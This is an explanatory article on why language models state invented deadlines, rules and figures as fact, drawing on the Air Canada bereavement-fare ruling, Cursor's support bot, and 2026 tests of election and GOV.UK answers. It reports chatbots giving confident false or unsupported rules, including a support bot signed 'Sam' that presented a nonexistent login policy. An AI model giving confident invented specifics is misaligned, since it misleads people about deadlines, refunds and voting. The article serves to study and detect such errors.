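# Confabulated specifics in language-model answers: why invented deadlines and rules look authoritative and how to detect them

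## What a confabulated specific is

A confabulated specific is a precise detail that a language model states as fact, but that neither the model's training nor any document supplied to it supports. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many practical questions, and the answers often depend on a procedural detail such as a date, time limit, threshold, fee, required document or rule. A reader who acts on a wrong one can miss a voting deadline, or pay full price expecting a refund they won't get.

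The second of these happened to Jake Moffatt, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it in detail. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares that some airlines offer after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by completing the airline's Ticket Refund Application form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

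Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38, then applied for the refund on November 17. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline argued to the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. He held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

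The case probably was not an AI error, though people often cite it as an early one. An Air Canada spokesperson, quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, said the company had built the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence either way. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the bot may only have matched keywords to scripted replies. The case is therefore good evidence of what a wrong procedural detail looks like and what it costs, but it doesn't show how a language model produces one.

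A support email from April 2025 is an example of a confabulated rule. Users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who wrote to customer support got a reply signed "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quoted the email as presenting "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

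### The parts of a procedural detail

The time limit in the Air Canada answer looks like one fact but combines a number, a unit, a starting event, a group of people covered, a set of exceptions and an authority. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right.

The number was 90. WestJet, another Canadian airline, also accepts bereavement requests after travel, but only within seven days of the end of the trip, according to the travel publisher Fodor's. An answer that gave WestJet's limit as 90 days would be wrong because of the number alone. The unit matters as much. For a ticket issued on November 11, 2022, a 90-day limit ends on February 9, 2023, but a limit of 90 business days would last until the middle of March.

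The event that starts the 90 days is easier to overlook. Air Canada has a separate *Refund Policy in Case of Death* for trips that someone has to cancel because of a death. It also has a 90-day limit, and travel agents can file the request through an application of the same name, but the 90 days run from the return date on the ticket. An older version of the bereavement policy counted from the death. In Moffatt's case, the possible deadlines fall within a week of one another: February 9 counting from the death or the first ticket, February 14 from the second ticket, and February 16 from the return flight. A claim filed on February 15 would have been on time only if the 90 days ran from the return flight. For a trip booked half a year ahead, 90 days from the date of issue would be over before departure. Even lawyers and legal journalists have misstated the starting event. National Magazine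 and *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, a law firm's summary of the case by Hong and Foster, both gave the chatbot's limit as 90 days after the flight instead of 90 days after the ticket was issued.

In August 2002, a user whom the frequent-flyer forum FlyerTalk labelled an Air Canada representative posted the airline's bereavement fare policy at the time. *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?* (Yiu, 2002) lists aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews among the eligible relatives. The airline's later *Bereavement travel* page omits them. Grandchildren appear on both lists, so Moffatt would have qualified under either, but a niece who was given the right deadline and the old list would book a fare she wasn't eligible for.

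The chatbot's answer got the exceptions wrong. Air Canada excluded requests made after travel, so the 90-day deadline was for an application the airline would not accept. The later page also excludes the cheapest economy fares within North America, an exception that an otherwise perfect summary could easily omit.

The last part is the authority, in this case a link to a real page on the right subject that contradicted the chatbot's answer. The refund form was also real. Someone who checked the answer by searching Air Canada's site for "90 days" and "Ticket Refund" could find both in the policy on cancelled trips, and might be reassured. Checking a procedural detail means checking that one source supports all its parts together, for the case at hand.

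### Four kinds of error

An invented detail has no source behind it. Cursor's bot, for example, stated a one-device rule when the company had no such login policy, past or present, that the bot could have misreported.

An outdated detail was once correct. The Air Canada policy that Yiu posted in 2002 let passengers on some international flights apply for a refund after the trip, within 90 days of the bereavement, if they could not show a death certificate beforehand. An undated CTV News guide describes much the same arrangement. As late as June 2017, FlyerTalk user JB0591 thanked the airline in *Bereavement Fare* for applying the reduced fare after travel. Air Canada has since ended the practice, so an answer that describes it as current is outdated.

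A misapplied detail is a real rule given for the wrong place, person or situation. For example, Air Canada allows refund claims for up to 90 days after the ticketed return date when a death prevented a trip or cut it short. A model misapplies that rule if it gives the same deadline to a passenger who has already flown to a funeral and back at full fare, because a different policy covers that case.

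The remaining kind is a detail more precise than the evidence allows. An Air Canada agent told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be approximately $380 each way. A chatbot that had only this to go on and answered "$381.50" would have support for the rough figure and none for the last digits. Those digits are confabulated even though the rough figure is sound, which is why this kind overlaps with invention. The tribunal also had to turn "approximately $380" into an exact sum, but it gave its reason: Air Canada was best placed to supply the true fare and had offered no other figure. (Exactness did not protect the award from a slip. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal calculated damages from a total of $1,630.36.)

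The Air Canada chatbot probably didn't invent its rule, since the airline had previously allowed refunds after travel and had a 90-day limit. But both versions of the old rule that mention the limit apply it to international flights and count from the death, whereas Moffatt was flying within Canada and the chatbot counted from the date of issue. Most likely, the chatbot gave an old rule that had been poorly transcribed or extended to cover domestic trips, which would make its answer both outdated and misapplied. Nobody outside the airline can confirm this.

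Each kind of error calls for a different check. The date on a source can expose an outdated rule. A misapplied rule may have a current, genuine source, so the only way to catch it is to compare the rule's scope with the person's situation. A search for an invented rule finds nothing, but a search can also miss a real rule because the right page is hard to find. Excess precision is evident when the source gives only a rough figure.

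### Why the wording does not give the error away

The sentence "You can apply for a refund within 90 days of the death" was correct for an Air Canada passenger on an eligible international flight in 2002. It would be outdated for the same passenger after the policy changed, and misapplied for someone on a domestic flight in 2002. If a chatbot gave the same sentence in answer to a question about Porter, which according to CTV News offered no bereavement fares, a reader could check Porter's policy and establish that the sentence was wrong, but not whether the chatbot had carried over Air Canada's rule or made one up. The wording is the same in every case and doesn't show where it came from, when someone asked or on whose behalf.

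Rules and procedures seem especially prone to this. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) pairs 212 answers that a non-expert wrote from memory with verified answers of similar length. The wrong answers to regulatory and procedural questions kept the vocabulary of the field. One, about the Roth IRA (an American retirement account), wrongly stated that withdrawals are taxed at a flat 15% and that payouts are compulsory from age 65, but used only terms that belong to retirement accounts. A wrong answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR was easier to spot because it used words from the neighbouring subject of protein folding. The dataset shows that an answer about rules can sound right even when every figure in it is wrong, but because one person wrote all the wrong answers, it doesn't indicate how often language models make such errors.

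Doctors face the same difficulty with patients who fill gaps in memory with things that never happened. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that most such accounts are plausible, and that an observer who does not know the patient's circumstances cannot tell them from true memories. One patient, MG, told a radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist did not suspect that the story was false.

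### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

Clinicians call what MG did confabulation, a term that goes back to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Later researchers called the second kind provoked, since a question can set it off. The provoked kind is the closer parallel to a chatbot, which invents a deadline because somebody has asked for one.

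Another patient, Henry, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, had memory loss from damage to the front of the brain. He correctly said that he was married with four children. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, but it had been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. His first error is a small example of a confabulated specific, a false number and unit given among correct statements, and his second is another invention that supports the first.

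Henry was not lying. A liar says what he believes to be false and wants someone else to believe it. Clinicians define confabulation by the absence of any such aim: *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes false memories produced "without intention to deceive" and held with a strong feeling of rightness. That feeling is the part of the analogy to leave behind, since a model's confident wording is no evidence that it feels anything. The rest carries over well enough. Nobody needs to suppose that the Cursor bot meant to mislead anyone in order to explain its email. (The law is similar on this point. Negligent misrepresentation, the wrong for which Air Canada paid, requires carelessness and no intent.)

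AI researchers use "hallucination" more often than "confabulation", and more loosely. They first used it for generated text that departed from a source, such as a summary with a claim that wasn't in the original, and later for false statements in general. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered its survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. In medicine, a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model answering a question about refunds doesn't perceive anything. *Confabulation* (2024) gives this as one reason some writers prefer "confabulation", but concedes that both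 words are psychiatric analogies that liken software to a person.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrow sense. They ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings, under varied instructions and settings. If the model answers wrongly and with confidence every time, they call the error a confabulation and infer that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after the people who reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. A confabulated specific can be either kind of error, because a wrong deadline is unsupported even if the model would have given the right one when the question was worded differently.

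A confabulated specific can be true, although many older clinical definitions of confabulation required falsity. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that confabulation differs from memory in its causal history, because the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on an earlier experience of the event. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* adds that the same process can produce a true account or a false one. Similarly, a model with no information about an agency's appeal period may answer "30 days" because that is a common length for such periods, and happen to be right. The answer is still unsupported, and the same guess will be wrong for an agency whose limit is 45 days.

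### What counts as support

If support is the test, it matters where a model could have got a detail. The first possible origin is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The collection can contain a 2002 forum post describing an airline's policy alongside the airline's later policy, and predicting text well does not by itself require working out which is still in force. It may mention a small agency's filing limit once or never, and it doesn't include changes made to a rule after the collection closes.

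Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, people's ratings and graded tasks. It can add facts, but much of its effect is on how the model responds, including whether it answers directly, how it expresses doubt and what it does when it has little relevant information. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" can push a model towards guessing.

The other origin is retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. A support bot with retrieval can have the company's policy in its input, so a detail missing from pretraining may still be well supported. But retrieval can also return the wrong passage. A search for "refund", "death" and "90 days" on Air Canada's site might well return the policy on cancelled trips, and even a faithful summary of that page would give a passenger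 in Moffatt's position the wrong rule.

When neither origin supplies the detail, a model can abstain, or decline to answer, instead of inventing it. It can also abstain on only part of a question. For example, a bot could explain that the airline offers bereavement fares and refer the customer to a member of staff for the time limit. To know when to abstain, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred deadlines at 80% confidence, about eighty will be correct and twenty wrong. An operator could set such a model to state a deadline at 95% confidence and refer the customer to the policy page at 40%. With a badly calibrated model, the same cut-off would let wrong deadlines through and hold back correct ones.

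## How often chatbots get real rules and deadlines wrong

An operator choosing such a cut-off needs to know how often chatbots get procedural details wrong. Several groups measured this in 2026, mostly by asking about voting in that November's US midterm elections. The error rates they found for election answers vary from 0% to 36%, largely because the groups asked different questions and counted different things as errors. None of these headline rates separates invented details from outdated or misapplied ones, so they give only a rough idea of how common invention could be.

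### Voting rules in ten states

The most detailed test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni sent 2,400 prompts in June 2026 to six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as when to mail a ballot so that it counts, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, and the models could search the web.

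Before scoring anything, the ISD team compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then assigned the codes. Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. (The models did better on the leading questions, refuting the false claim in 91% of English answers.)

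ISD treats the 12% of answers that were outdated or inaccurate as the ones that could mislead a voter, but that figure is probably too low. ISD defines an incomplete answer as one that a voter could follow and still "hit a failure", such as a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. Some of the omissions were minor, so the share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is between 12% and 29%.

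The code for inaccurate answers covers confabulated specifics, because it applies to an answer that "invents a requirement, deadline, document, or contact". It also applies to answers that contradict the official rules in any other way or present a conditional outcome as automatic. The 6% is therefore closer to an upper limit on false inventions than to an estimate of them. Even so, it could miss some false inventions in answers that analysts coded as outdated, and it leaves out guesses that happened to be right, since those would pass as accurate.

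Each model gave 150 English answers, so the margin of error on its score is about eight percentage points. GPT-5.5 (89% accurate and complete) and Gemini (84%) were clearly ahead of the other four models, which scored between 61% and 66%. The order within either group could easily change on a second run.

ISD chose the ten states partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, so a nationwide sample might produce fewer errors. But elections attract a lot of official guidance and news coverage, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots may do worse on less visible civic procedures.

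### Mostly old rules, where the kind of error is clear

Six models answered each of the 150 ordinary questions in two languages, giving twelve answers per question. Four questions drew at least seven outdated or inaccurate answers each. These four, less than 3% of the questions, produced about a tenth of all such answers, and in three of them the main problem was an old rule.

When asked what documents a Minnesota absentee voter needs, models often gave answers requiring the voter's witness to be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter, although any adult US citizen has been able to serve as a witness since 2024. In at least one language, all six models gave answers allowing Pennsylvania officials to reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written it wrongly, which a 2025 court decision had barred. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline for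 fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona.

The remaining question, from Ohio, was whether someone who missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. The models oversimplified. They directed voters to the wrong polling place and overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot at the wrong location. Election workers set provisional ballots aside until they confirm eligibility.

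Other errors are harder to classify. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, when it was November 3. ISD counts this as inaccurate, not outdated, but Election Day was November 4 in 2025, so the model may have attached the old day to the new year. Several answers wrongly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. The answers alone don't show whether this was a real rule from a more permissive state or a guess.

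In Arizona no model scored above 70%, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard for any model to find. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina, so the information was evidently available to some models and the others failed to find or use it. This seems a reasonable inference, though each state score is based on few answers.

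Search matters here too. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The models had probably not searched for these answers and so had only their training to draw on, which is when invention is most likely. But the questions on which models skipped the search may have differed from the rest, so the missing search may not account for the whole gap.

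### Accurate answers that leave out the rule

Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot. In 2026 a ballot without them still counted if the voter's signature matched the one on file. When ISD asked chatbots directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Answers to three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah should also have covered the rule, but only 9 of 36 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

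So the models could provide the information, but whether a voter received it depended on the question. A voter who already knows about the digits can ask about them and will probably get a good answer, but one who asks "Can I vote by mail in Utah?" probably won't be told about them. Five of the nine answers that did mention the requirement didn't indicate that a ballot without the digits could still count. The numbers are small and concern one rule, but ISD's analysts saw the same tendency elsewhere in their data. Testing a chatbot with direct questions about individual rules will therefore make it look more dependable than it is in ordinary use.

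*AI and Elections* (2026), by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on election administration, found a wider gap between accuracy and completeness. Researchers questioned ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In September and October 2025, they collected 497 answers about registration and election dates in six states and found a factual error in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers to a longer list of questions in three states and found no errors.

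That drop to zero probably overstates the improvement. In early February Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no deadlines that could be wrong. The questions and states had also changed. Zero errors in the 323 or fewer written answers is still a good result, but it is compatible with a true error rate of around 1%, or higher if repeated answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

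Many of those accurate answers weren't much use. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 88.9% of the answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. The exception was a question about the nearest polling place, for which it mentioned the website in 88.2% of answers. Abstaining on part of that question worked, because ChatGPT didn't know the voter's address and could sensibly send the voter to the state's lookup tool. When asked about a registration deadline, ChatGPT had a date to offer and was much less likely to add where the voter could confirm it.

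### Differences between chatbots and the companies' replies

A larger test ran closer to the election. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had collected from seven AI products by late October, covering 63 contested races. The political consultancy Dewey Square Group did the research. Only some of the answers are about how to vote, because the test also covered candidates.

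NPR covered the results on November 2, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, turning up on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

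Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% therefore describes hardly any of the products well, and adding or dropping one product would change it noticeably.

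One of Claude's errors was to give registration deadlines for voters in Michigan's 4th congressional district that were too late. This is more dangerous than giving a deadline that is too early, because voters who rely on the later date may miss the real one. With an early date, they will register with time to spare or, at worst, give up too soon. Michigan also lets people register in person up to and on Election Day, which would help some voters who missed the earlier deadline, but only if they found out in time. A late deadline could be left over from an earlier election, taken from another state's rules, or invented, and the wrong date alone isn't enough to tell which.

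Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the research had gone through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good reported that Claude's answers on the web were similar to those from the developer interface. This partly answers the objection, but the comparison was internal. The same doubt applies to ISD's figures, since only Meta's model answered through its public chatbot. A developer interface leaves out safeguards such as the banner that Claude displays on election questions. According to States United, the banner sends users to a voter service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, where they can check a deadline, but it doesn't correct a wrong one in Claude's answer.

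Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That objection seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. If so, it doesn't address ChatGPT's one-in-ten figure.

Answer quality also varies with the user's language. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Almost two thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers, but the share of outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Gardner also reports significant gaps between the two languages.

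### Benefits, taxes and other public services

Outside elections, the largest test concerns the British government's website, GOV.UK. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses 22,066 questions and reference answers about benefits, tax, immigration, driving and other services. The researchers gave the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages to a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B. They told it to make up a person of a certain age, region and income, write a question that person might ask, and answer it from the page alone. To make the questions sound natural, they modelled the style on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. Three people then checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice.

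The researchers put questions from this set to 11 models, which answered without searching. To score the answers, a small classifier first sets aside any that amount to a refusal or an "I don't know". A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the rest into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks whether the reference answer supports each claim.

The score combines two fractions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall, $R$, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. The score is

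$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and it equals 1 only if every claim has support and there are at least as many supported claims as reference facts.

When the prompt included no example answers, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The typical answer scored higher than these averages. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have scored very badly.

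Despite those bad answers, the models almost never declined to answer. Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%, but the classifier wrongly labels about 0.7% of answers as abstentions, so only Kimi-K2's rate stood out from the noise. Qwen was instructed to write only questions that the page could settle, but the models under test didn't have the page. The long tail of poor scores suggests they often answered when they should have abstained.

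On average, the models also made between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference contained. In a second run, the researchers included three example questions and answers in the prompt. Six of the 11 models gave shorter answers, and five of those scored lower. Four of the five that gave longer answers scored higher.

The scoring formula favours length to some extent, so higher scores for longer answers do not necessarily mean that they are more accurate. Suppose a reference contains eight facts. A short answer with six claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and a score of 0.86. A long answer with 24 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and the same score of 0.86. For someone worried about invention, the short answer is plainly better, because the long one has six unsupported claims, any of which could be an invented time limit.

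An "unsupported" claim can also be true, because each reference is only a short paragraph based on one page. A true statement from another GOV.UK page counts against a model just as much as an invented eligibility rule. And because a model wrote the references, some contain doubtful details. One, about help for employers who owe a tax refund, says processing usually takes three weeks, "but" up to 10 days for those who provide bank details.

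One of the example answers that the researchers showed to the models has a similar flaw. It says that under Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme in which the government tops up what parents pay into an account, the top-up is 20% of the parent's payment. The government adds £2 for every £8 the parent pays in, which is 25% of the payment and 20% of the total. A parent who paid in £800 would expect £160 from the example and receive £200. Because 20% is the correct share of the total, a search for "20%" would seem to confirm the error.

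Majithia and colleagues argue that governments need evidence like this before they put chatbots into public services, as the British government has considered doing with GOV.UK Chat. The scores help governments rank models and spot topics where they do badly, but they can't be used to estimate how many claimants would hear of a rule that doesn't exist.

In a Business NH Magazine article on a smaller audit in New Hampshire, the civic group Citizens Count reported that chatbots tended to treat any bill the state legislature had considered as if it were law. Google's Gemini described a business tax credit for child care, but its source was a 2024 bill that never passed. ChatGPT and Perplexity said that massage establishments needed a licence and cited a 2022 bill that legislators had sent for further study.

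The chatbots didn't make up the contents, but no source supported the claim that these rules were law. The rules are therefore confabulated under the definition used here. They aren't outdated or misapplied, because they were never in force and apply to nobody. They are also harder to catch than most inventions, because a reader who follows the link will find an official document with the same details.

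### What has changed since 2024

The results were much worse two years earlier. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), more than 40 election officials and other experts rated the models' answers to 26 questions. A majority of raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News, and they found more than a third incomplete or harmful.

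Nevada has allowed people to register on the day they vote since 2019, but PBS reported that four of the five models said registration would close weeks before Election Day. That was Nevada's old rule and is still the rule in many other states, so the models may have repeated an outdated rule or applied another state's. By contrast, Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state has ever allowed. This is one of the few election errors on record that is almost certainly an invention.

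Soon after President Biden left the race on July 21, 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. This implied that the Democrats could no longer put a new candidate on the ballot there. The deadline had not passed in any of the nine. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but screenshots of the answer spread widely, and the chatbot kept repeating it for more than a week. In August five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, complained in an open letter to Elon Musk, X's owner. X then changed Grok to direct people with election questions to the government website Vote.gov.

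Some of the improvement since then is surely real. Across States United's two rounds of testing, ChatGPT's error rate on registration and election dates fell from 8.2% to zero within a few months. The errors also look different. Four out of five models got Nevada's rule wrong when it was about five years old, whereas the rules that most models got wrong in ISD's test had changed in 2024 or later.

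Web search probably explains much of this. The 2024 testers used developer interfaces, and they noted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. In early 2024 those interfaces generally returned only what a model had learned in training, whereas ISD's models could search the web. A search will usually find a rule that has stood for five years, but if the rule changed recently, it may well return the old page. Nobody has rerun the 2024 questions on current models under the same conditions, so we can only guess how much of the gain comes from search and how much from better models.

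### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The measured failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In May 2026 the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed when bias and poor choice of sources also counted.

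| Test | Answers behind the rate | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues | 900 English answers on voting, with web search | Old rules, or a conflict with official rules; omissions have their own code | 12%, or 29% with omissions |
| Innovating for the Public Good, via Bot Mutiny | October 2026 answers on voting logistics from seven products | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9%; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
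| States United, second round | 402 answers, some of them only links | Any checkable claim that conflicts with official state websites | 0% |
| Majithia and colleagues | 500 to 7,355 questions per model, no web search | Claims missing from one reference answer, and reference facts missing from the reply | Average score of 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 |
| Forum AI, via Bloomberg Government | Answers about elections from four chatbots | At least one factual error | 36%; 90% with bias and sourcing |
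| Proof News, 2024 | 26 questions to each of five models | A majority of raters call the answer inaccurate | About half |

If an answer about voting by mail in Utah got everything right but left out the four digits, ISD would code it as incomplete. States United would count it as accurate, and Innovating for the Public Good most likely would too. Under the CitizenQuery method, its recall would drop slightly. If the answer included the digits but added an invented phone number for the election office, ISD would give it the worst code. The CitizenQuery score would hardly change, because an answer with one unsupported claim among 20 still scores 0.97.

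Answer length distorts any error rate that counts whole answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. Two chatbots with equally reliable claims can therefore have very different error rates because one writes longer answers. States United and Forum AI both count an answer as wrong if it contains any error, so length affects their rates.

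Averaging the results would also give the most weight to the source with the most answers, which is Innovating for the Public Good by a wide margin. It would also mix results from states chosen for their difficulty with answers to simple questions about election dates. To find out how often chatbots invent rules, researchers would have to look for each wrong detail in earlier versions of the rule, in other jurisdictions' rules and in the pages the model retrieved, then count the details that appear in none of them. ISD's ground-truth answers would be a good place to start, since they already record the current rule for all 150 questions.

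## How next-word prediction fills in a detail the model never learned

A language model produces an invented deadline the same way it produces a correct one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot that isn't searching the web how long they have to appeal a decision by a small county's housing office. The office allows 21 days, but the model's training text didn't include that rule. So far, the chatbot has written "You must appeal within".

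Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. The model takes the question and the unfinished answer as a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Each part of the context shifts these probabilities. "Within" makes a number likely, "appeal" favours the periods that agencies and courts use, and the county's name would favour 21 if training had linked the two. Since it hasn't, the name contributes little, and the probabilities reflect appeals in general. They might look like this (the percentages are made up for illustration):

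| Days | 30 | 60 | 90 | 14 | 45 | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The percentages would be the same whether the office allowed 10 days or 120, because the true limit played no part in the calculation. There is also no entry for "unknown". The model could have started a different sentence, such as "Check your decision letter for the deadline", but after "You must appeal within", a number is by far the most natural continuation.

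### The form of a rule and its value

Decision letters, statutes and help pages contain thousands of sentences that state a deadline or rule, so a model learns the form of these sentences from many examples. But the specific deadline or rule for one county's housing office may appear in only one document.

Models also seem to learn what is typical before they learn specific facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025) tracked models as they learned facts about individuals from short biographies. The models first learned how common each value was across all the individuals, and at the end of that phase they performed like an ideal predictor with no knowledge of any individual. Progress then stalled while the models developed the internal circuits for recall, and they began linking particular people to particular values only after that. For a rule that appears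 once or never in the training data, a model may in effect remain in the first phase, having learned what appeal periods are usually like but nothing about the one in question.

A model can fill in a detail that has the right format but is impossible. Japan's traditional calendar counts years within an emperor's reign, and the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) reports that several models produced dates such as "Heisei 37" on tasks that crossed the end of the era. For the one model whose training text was public, the errors seemed to occur because certain expressions were missing from that text.

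The same thing happens with words, such as dissertation titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave titles that were plausible for a computer scientist but wrong. DeepSeek's answer also placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, but Kalai completed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

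A model may also know the coarse part of a detail and fill in the rest. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), which asked models to date events, performance was at least 27% lower for naming the right day than for naming the right year. The requested format included the day and month, so a model that knew only the year still had to fill them in.

### Default numbers

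No study seems to have measured which deadlines models produce most often when they haven't learned the rule. Evidence from other tasks suggests that the number a model defaults to depends on the kind of number the context requires.

When a language model fills in a number, it can be biased towards small digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that digits in a 22.4-terabyte training collection closely follow Benford's law, in which low digits are much more common than high ones. When the model Mistral-7B got a number wrong, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly towards low values. Models can also favour round numbers, at least in some tasks. In *CBEval* (2024), a model that gave 1,000 student essays marks out of 100 favoured multiples of 5.

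Requests for a random number produce nearly the opposite result. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the exact probability that models give to each whole number in a range. It compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. For the range from 1 to 100, the tuned models' most common favourite was 42. Before tuning, the models gave multiples of 10 about their fair share of the probability, and afterwards they gave them between 0% and 12% of it. An earlier study of six models in seven languages, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), found that the favourites in that range were 37, 47 and 73.

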